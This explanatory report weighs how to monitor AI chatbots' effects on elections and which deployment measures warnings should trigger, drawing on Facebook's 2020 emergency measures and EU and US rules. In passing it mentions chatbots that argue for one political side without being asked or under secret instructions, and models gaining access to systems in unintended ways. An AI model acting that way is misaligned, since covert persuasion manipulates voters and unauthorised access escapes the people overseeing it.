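new odds = old odds × weight of finding 1 × weight of finding 2 × …

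Here is an invented example for the claim that using a particular chatbot lowers trust in elections.

| Possible finding | The chatbot lowers trust | Distrustful people choose the chatbot | A disputed election lowers trust | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use and distrust rise together | 90% | 80% | 90% | 1 |
| Trust falls after an update, but only among this chatbot's users | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
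| Trust falls among randomly chosen people who get the chatbot | 40% | 5% | 5% | 8 |

The shared trend has a weight of 1, so it doesn't change the probability, however strong the correlation. If the team began with a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the fall after the update would raise it to 36 percent. A trial that also found a fall would then raise it to 82 percent. A trial that found no fall would have a weight of 0.63 (0.60/0.95) and lower the probability from 36 to 26 percent.

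The team may multiply weights only when the findings are independent, so two analyses of the same survey count once. It should also treat system-wide effects as a separate claim with its own probabilities. If AI lowers everyone's trust through news coverage, a trial on individuals might still have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, compared with 95 percent if AI has no effect. A null result would then have a weight of about 0.95 (0.90 divided by 0.95) and should barely change anyone's mind about that claim.

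## Which deployment decisions should such monitoring inform, and who would make them?

Most warnings of political crises are false alarms, so anyone who receives one has to decide how much to spend on a danger that probably won't arrive. A simple rule is to take a measure when

cost of the measure < probability of harm × share of the loss it would avert × size of the loss

When the Political Instability Task Force's model flagged a country, a crisis followed about 7 percent of the time. At that rate, a measure that would avert a tenth of a crisis's damage is worth taking if it costs less than 0.7 percent of that damage (0.07 × 0.1). For a crisis that would do $10 billion of damage, the limit is $70 million.

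In the same test, a crisis followed in 0.3 percent of the cases the model didn't flag, so the spending limit in those cases is 0.03 percent of the loss, or $3 million. A measure that costs less than that is worth taking in every country, and one that costs more than $70 million isn't worth taking even in flagged countries. The warning therefore changes only decisions about measures that cost between $3 million and $70 million.

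The limits are lower for measures that concern AI, because AI is at most one of many causes of a crisis. Nobody has measured AI's share of the risk, but if it were 5 percent and a measure removed half of that, the measure would avert 2.5 percent of the loss, and the limit in a flagged country would fall to $17.5 million.

The limit applies to the total cost, so a measure is easier to justify if it can be stopped early. Suppose a measure costs 0.1 percent of the loss each month. Running it for a year costs 1.2 percent, which exceeds the limit. But if a review after two months lets the team stop in 10 of every 14 flagged countries, while continuing in the one where a crisis is coming, the average cost falls to about 0.49 percent (0.2 + 4/14 × 1.0) and the measure becomes worthwhile. Weak warnings can therefore justify low-cost, reversible steps, but not banning a product or cancelling an election.

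An audit of chatbot answers gives a much stronger warning, because auditors can look up the right answer. A wrong election date does far less harm than a civil war, but correcting it takes almost no effort, so the company should do it the same day.

Some harms are hard to express in money. For example, a filter that hides a true post about election fraud harms the person who wrote it and everyone who would have read it. People will disagree about how to weigh that against a small reduction in the risk of violence, but if they write down their estimates, they can at least see where they differ.

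### Six measures and their triggers

The triggers below are proposals based on the indicators a monitoring team could realistically collect.

| Measure | Trigger | Main cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send voting questions to official sources | One confirmed wrong date, or two audit rounds above the alarm level | Users lose a direct answer | Restore written answers after a clean audit |
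| Limit bulk political content | A network of fake accounts that reached many different people | Honest campaigns must apply for exemptions | Let the limit expire after the vote |
| Restrict hidden or personalised persuasion | Tests in which a chatbot argues for one side without being asked | Chatbots may become too timid to correct false beliefs | Change the instructions back |
| Delay a release in a country about to vote | A large rise in errors or persuasiveness in tests before release | Users wait for a better product | Set an end date in advance |
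| Return to the previous version | A sudden shift in answers after an update, with no shift in rival chatbots | Users lose improvements, including security fixes | Release a corrected update |
| Share more data with researchers | An alarm that public data cannot explain | Staff time and risks to privacy | Close access, though copies may remain |

Sending people to official sources takes little effort, but companies can do it badly, as Google did in February 2026 when the text of its AI search results stopped mentioning states' official election websites. Auditors should test these referrals as carefully as the answers they replace. Where the government has taken over the election commission, official sources alone are unsuitable, and a chatbot should also link to independent election observers.

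Limits on bulk content need to distinguish a party that translates one speech into twelve languages from a customer who orders 5,000 comments written as if by different voters. A blanket limit would catch many honest users, since half of the election uses that Kapoor and Narayanan examined weren't deceptive. It would also miss propagandists who run open models themselves.

A ban on using personal data in political arguments would probably achieve little, because tailoring arguments to the individual made them little more persuasive in the largest persuasion experiments. A more useful rule would forbid chatbots from arguing for a political position unless the user has asked for the argument or knows that someone instructed the chatbot to make it. This would rule out the secret instruction that Velez and colleagues tested, while still allowing a chatbot to answer a conspiracy theorist with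 evidence.

A company that operates worldwide can't stop all releases around every election. If 60 countries hold national elections in a year and each has a four-week protected period, an average of four to five will be under way at any time. The company could instead hold back the new version only in countries about to vote. A delay could harm voters if the new version makes fewer mistakes about polling places than the old one, so the company should use test results to decide whether to delay.

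Rollback works best when a single update causes a sudden change, as may have happened with Grok's claims about South Africa. The company has to keep the old version ready to run and record the date of every change. If answers have drifted over several months, there may be no single update to undo.

A company needn't wait for a warning to release weekly counts of conversation topics, since they are easy to produce and reveal little about individuals. But closing researchers' access to detailed conversation records doesn't recover copies that someone has already made, so researchers who need such records should work with them on a secure system and take away only the results.

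### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

The best-documented case of a company changing its product to protect an election is Facebook's in 2020. Its staff prepared 63 "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of potentially harmful posts. A draft report by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol (January 6 Select Committee, 2023) gives dates for a dozen of them, and the table shows six of those.

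| Measure | Switched on | Lifted | Switched on again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Never | – |
| Slow the spread of links from new or unknown websites | 9 October | In steps, 1–10 December | Not recorded |
| Freeze comments in groups with high rates of hate speech and incitement | October | 1 December | 6–29 January |
| Demote posts containing keywords for false fraud claims | 5 November | 30 November | 6–30 January, for new claims |
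| Demote people who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 November | 3 December | 14–29 January |
| Demote low-quality news and promote high-quality news | 7 November | In steps, 7 November level cut from 1 December and ended on 10 December | 13 January–16 February |

By early December, Facebook's measurements of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels, and the company set 8 December as its target date for lifting the measures. The committee's staff found that Facebook lifted at least 34 of the 63 after that date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gives a lower figure, "as many as 22", from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. Three measures, including the freeze on comments, ended early by mistake. Facebook decided not to restore them, partly because the mistake was "not likely to be obvious".

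On 6 January, a mob stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. Users reported posts inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Facebook then began switching many of the measures back on. The rise in reports coincided with the attack and so came too late to prevent it.

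Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president for integrity, defended the company's decisions in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. He wrote that Facebook lifted some measures gradually as the warning signals subsided and kept many others until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company handled one part of a much larger plan, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

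He is right that nobody has shown that the measures would have prevented the attack. But the dates of the remaining risks were known in advance. Congress would certify the result on 6 January, and the new president would take office on 20 January. A better rule would have kept the measures in place until both dates had passed, even if incitement fell first. Facebook would then have grown more slowly for about six more weeks.

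### Did the measures work?

Facebook's measures probably reduced how much misinformation people saw. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, studied about a billion posts that American adults shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Daily views of widely shared misinformation fell from about 50 million in early July to almost none just before the election. They jumped the day after the vote and declined again in late November. In December, as Facebook was lifting the measures, views rose again and the number of misinformation posts that spread widely increased about tenfold.

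The timing suggests that the measures contributed to the decline, since one would expect more political misinformation as an election approaches and less in mid-December. But the decline began in July, well before the first measures with known dates, in October, so something else must also have contributed. There was no control group, and Meta did not give the academic researchers the further details they had requested about the measures. David Lazer told Northeastern University that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that "we can't really say which one of them mattered".

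Bagchi and colleagues, who found a smaller change with different data, also report that some Facebook employees claimed the company ended the measures in order to help its growth. The committee's staff thought that fear of angering Republican politicians influenced the company more than the pursuit of engagement did. An AI company could face both pressures, since restricting political answers can drive away users and anger a government.

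Showing people less from untrustworthy sources may not change what they think. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial during the same election that cut participants' exposure to such sources in their feeds by about 70 percent. The cut had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes registered in advance, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

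That result is good evidence against a quick effect on ordinary users' beliefs, but weaker evidence about the organisers of a protest. The first large "Stop the Steal" group, which spread the false claim that the election was stolen, gained more than 361,000 members in under 23 hours before Facebook removed it. Hundreds of others followed. In these groups, 0.3 percent of the members sent 30 percent of the invitations. A limit on daily invitations may have slowed this recruiting, but Facebook lifted it on 16 December. Such a limit could make a crowd harder to assemble even if it didn't change the average user's opinion.

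Facebook's standing penalties for repeat offenders applied mainly to pages and groups, but González-Bailón and colleagues found that individual users posted most of the misinformation. An AI company could leave a similar gap if it restricted only its public chatbot while propagandists were using its developer interface.

Speed also mattered when Twitter put click-through warnings on 456 prominent tweets between 27 October and 7 November. It covered about 45 percent of them within an hour, and half of all views came after the warning was in place. That share rose above 80 percent in election week, when the most staff were available. Twitter stopped using these warnings once the election had been called, although false claims about the result continued. The figures are Twitter's own, but they suggest that trained staff need to be in place before an election-week measure starts.

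### Who is required to act?

EU law imposes the strongest duties. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, including harm to civic discourse and elections. They must do this at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate steps in response, such as changing their algorithms or labelling fabricated images. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

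Article 36 lets the Commission act when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require a company to assess its role in the threat and take measures for up to three months, with one possible extension. The power covers only some threats to an election, so a wave of wrong answers about registration would probably not qualify unless it also endangered public security.

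These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its search feature has about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal, and the threshold for designation is 45 million. OpenAI will have to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

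Vermeulen and Lemoine note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the extra duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is therefore unclear how far the duties cover answers the model writes without searching the web, though a voter may not notice the difference. A rival chatbot below the threshold has none of these duties, even if its answers are worse.

A separate EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers models before and after release and helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in their most powerful models, one of which is harmful manipulation, including the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. The code is therefore the better fit for highly persuasive models, while the Digital Services Act is better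 suited to simple errors, such as a wrong polling address, that involve no manipulation.

AI companies' safety frameworks have treated persuasion differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle political misuse through its usage rules and investigations. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2024 policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough for a firm commitment. It separately prohibits election interference in its usage rules.

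Companies revise these documents often, so a monitoring team should check that it is using the current versions. Their thresholds also fit many of the indicators poorly. A company could stay below any threshold for severe manipulation even if its chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong deadline.

In the United States, the main new commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the risks named in the accord, which include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways, but not elections or other effects on society. The accord also covers "alignment", which an auditor might take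 to include a chatbot's hidden political slant, but nothing seems to require that reading.

The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December date before anyone has checked its AI's answers about voting. The simplest improvement would be to add election accuracy and political slant to the auditors' instructions, which the companies could do without a new law.

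### Censorship and self-interest

A government could use monitoring to silence its critics, for example by obtaining a list of flagged accounts and treating the genuine protesters on it as foreign bots. Even people with good intentions find it hard to separate false claims from political opinion. Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee's staff that banning false claims about the 2020 election would have been impossible without silencing a large part of the political right.

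The risk is a good reason to prefer measures that add information or slow automated posting over those that remove opinions. Monitors can publish totals without giving anyone a list of accounts, and an independent appeals body can review any account that a company restricts. These protections are weaker where the government also controls the courts, and it may be safer there not to collect information about individuals at all.

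Companies have a different conflict of interest. When a company limits a popular feature, it pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public. If it would bear 1 percent of the loss from a crisis, a measure worth $70 million to society is worth $700,000 to the company. It can therefore reject a worthwhile measure even if its managers accept the calculation.

Outside audits help, but the audited company usually pays for them. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by barring auditors from linking their fee to the result and from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row. The White House accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors. Under a stronger arrangement, a regulator or a group of universities would choose the auditor, all the companies would fund the audits, and the results would be published even when the audited company disagreed with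 them.

Monitoring is harder to protect when the government itself is eroding democracy. President Trump signed an executive order aimed at platforms' legal protection in May 2020, two days after Twitter first attached a fact-check to one of his tweets. A government can also withdraw funding, as the Trump administration did with the programmes that supported Machine Learning for Peace. An American regulator would be poorly placed to warn about the president, because the president appoints its leaders.

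Spreading the work across countries makes it harder for any one government to stop. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission, rather than a national regulator, supervises how very large services handle systemic risks. This would have helped in Hungary under Orbán, but it doesn't protect Americans. Companies could also publish the triggers for their deployment decisions before an election, so that any government demanding an exception would have to do so publicly. The companies would still be vulnerable to threats against their local staff or their contracts with that government.

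A measure that works can look like a waste of money, because the crisis doesn't happen. Counting crises cannot show whether the measure worked. If it lowered the risk in flagged countries from 7 to 6.3 percent, researchers would need about 20,000 flagged country-years with the measure and another 20,000 without it to detect the difference reliably, but the task force's model flagged only about 25 countries a year.

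Researchers can evaluate the earlier steps much sooner. They can check whether a link to an official website led fewer people to believe a wrong deadline, or whether a limit reduced the reach of fake accounts. If a company first introduced the link in a randomly chosen half of an American state's counties, a few weeks of surveys might be enough to measure its effect. A successful trial would show that the measure had its immediate effect, but not how many crises it prevented.

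### Why warnings go unheeded

At Facebook in 2020, staff who saw a problem could not get permission to study it. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, proposed a working group on posts that attacked the legitimacy of the election. By his account, Rosen replied that even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". The company had no policy against false claims of election fraud, so moderators could act against the new "Stop the Steal" groups only after they broke other rules. It acted against 43 of the 321 that appeared by the end of November.

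Facebook also reorganised its civic integrity team in December, while the team's work was still under way. The company said this would spread the team's expertise more widely, and the committee's staff found that managers had been planning it for months. Haugen thought it weakened the company's efforts at a critical time. Whatever the reason, a company should not reorganise the team that has to raise the alarm during the period between an election and the transfer of power.

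Defenders of democracy outside AI companies often disagree about how serious a threat is. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) divides them into three groups. Alarmists see an imminent danger and favour extraordinary steps such as general strikes or boycotts. Cautioners see some violations but want to keep to ordinary politics until the evidence is stronger. Strategic alarmists agree that the danger is real but avoid the most disruptive methods because they think these would lose them public support.

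Turkey's 2010 constitutional referendum divided people in this way. The government put 26 amendments to a single vote. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Cautioners judged the amendments one by one and supported the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists saw the court changes as part of a larger plan. Some strategic alarmists shared that suspicion but voted in favour, hoping to reduce polarisation. They disagreed mainly about the government's intentions, so more data about the text, which all of them could read, would not have resolved the disagreement.

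Waiting for certainty is risky because democracies that decline seldom recover fully. Of the 25 countries where Somer and McCoy find that democracy has gradually declined since 1990, only four had recovered their original level, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years. Raising the alarm too strongly can also do damage. Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 referendum on removing Hugo Chávez as fraudulent, then struggled to persuade its supporters to vote in local elections. Its boycott of the 2005 legislative elections helped Chávez's party gain complete control of the legislature. A dramatic announcement that AI has corrupted an election could discourage voters in the same way, even if the problem was only a small network of fake accounts.

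Repeated false alarms make agreement even harder. If each warning has a 7 percent chance of being right, ten independent warnings have a 48 percent chance of all being wrong (0.93¹⁰). Officials who had expected most warnings to come true would have stopped listening by then. A monitoring team should tell officials at the start how many false alarms to expect, and give a probability with every warning.

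Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing on a shared reading of the threat may matter even more than finding the right one. That makes sense for an opposition that has to act together, but a monitoring team that put agreement ahead of accuracy would soon be ignored. The team can still make agreement easier by choosing measures that both cautioners and alarmists can support. A cautioner can support correcting a wrong polling date or publishing weekly data without believing that democracy is in danger, and an alarmist can accept the same steps as a beginning. If the two sides also agree before an election on what would justify a stronger measure, they can avoid arguing about each other's motives during it.
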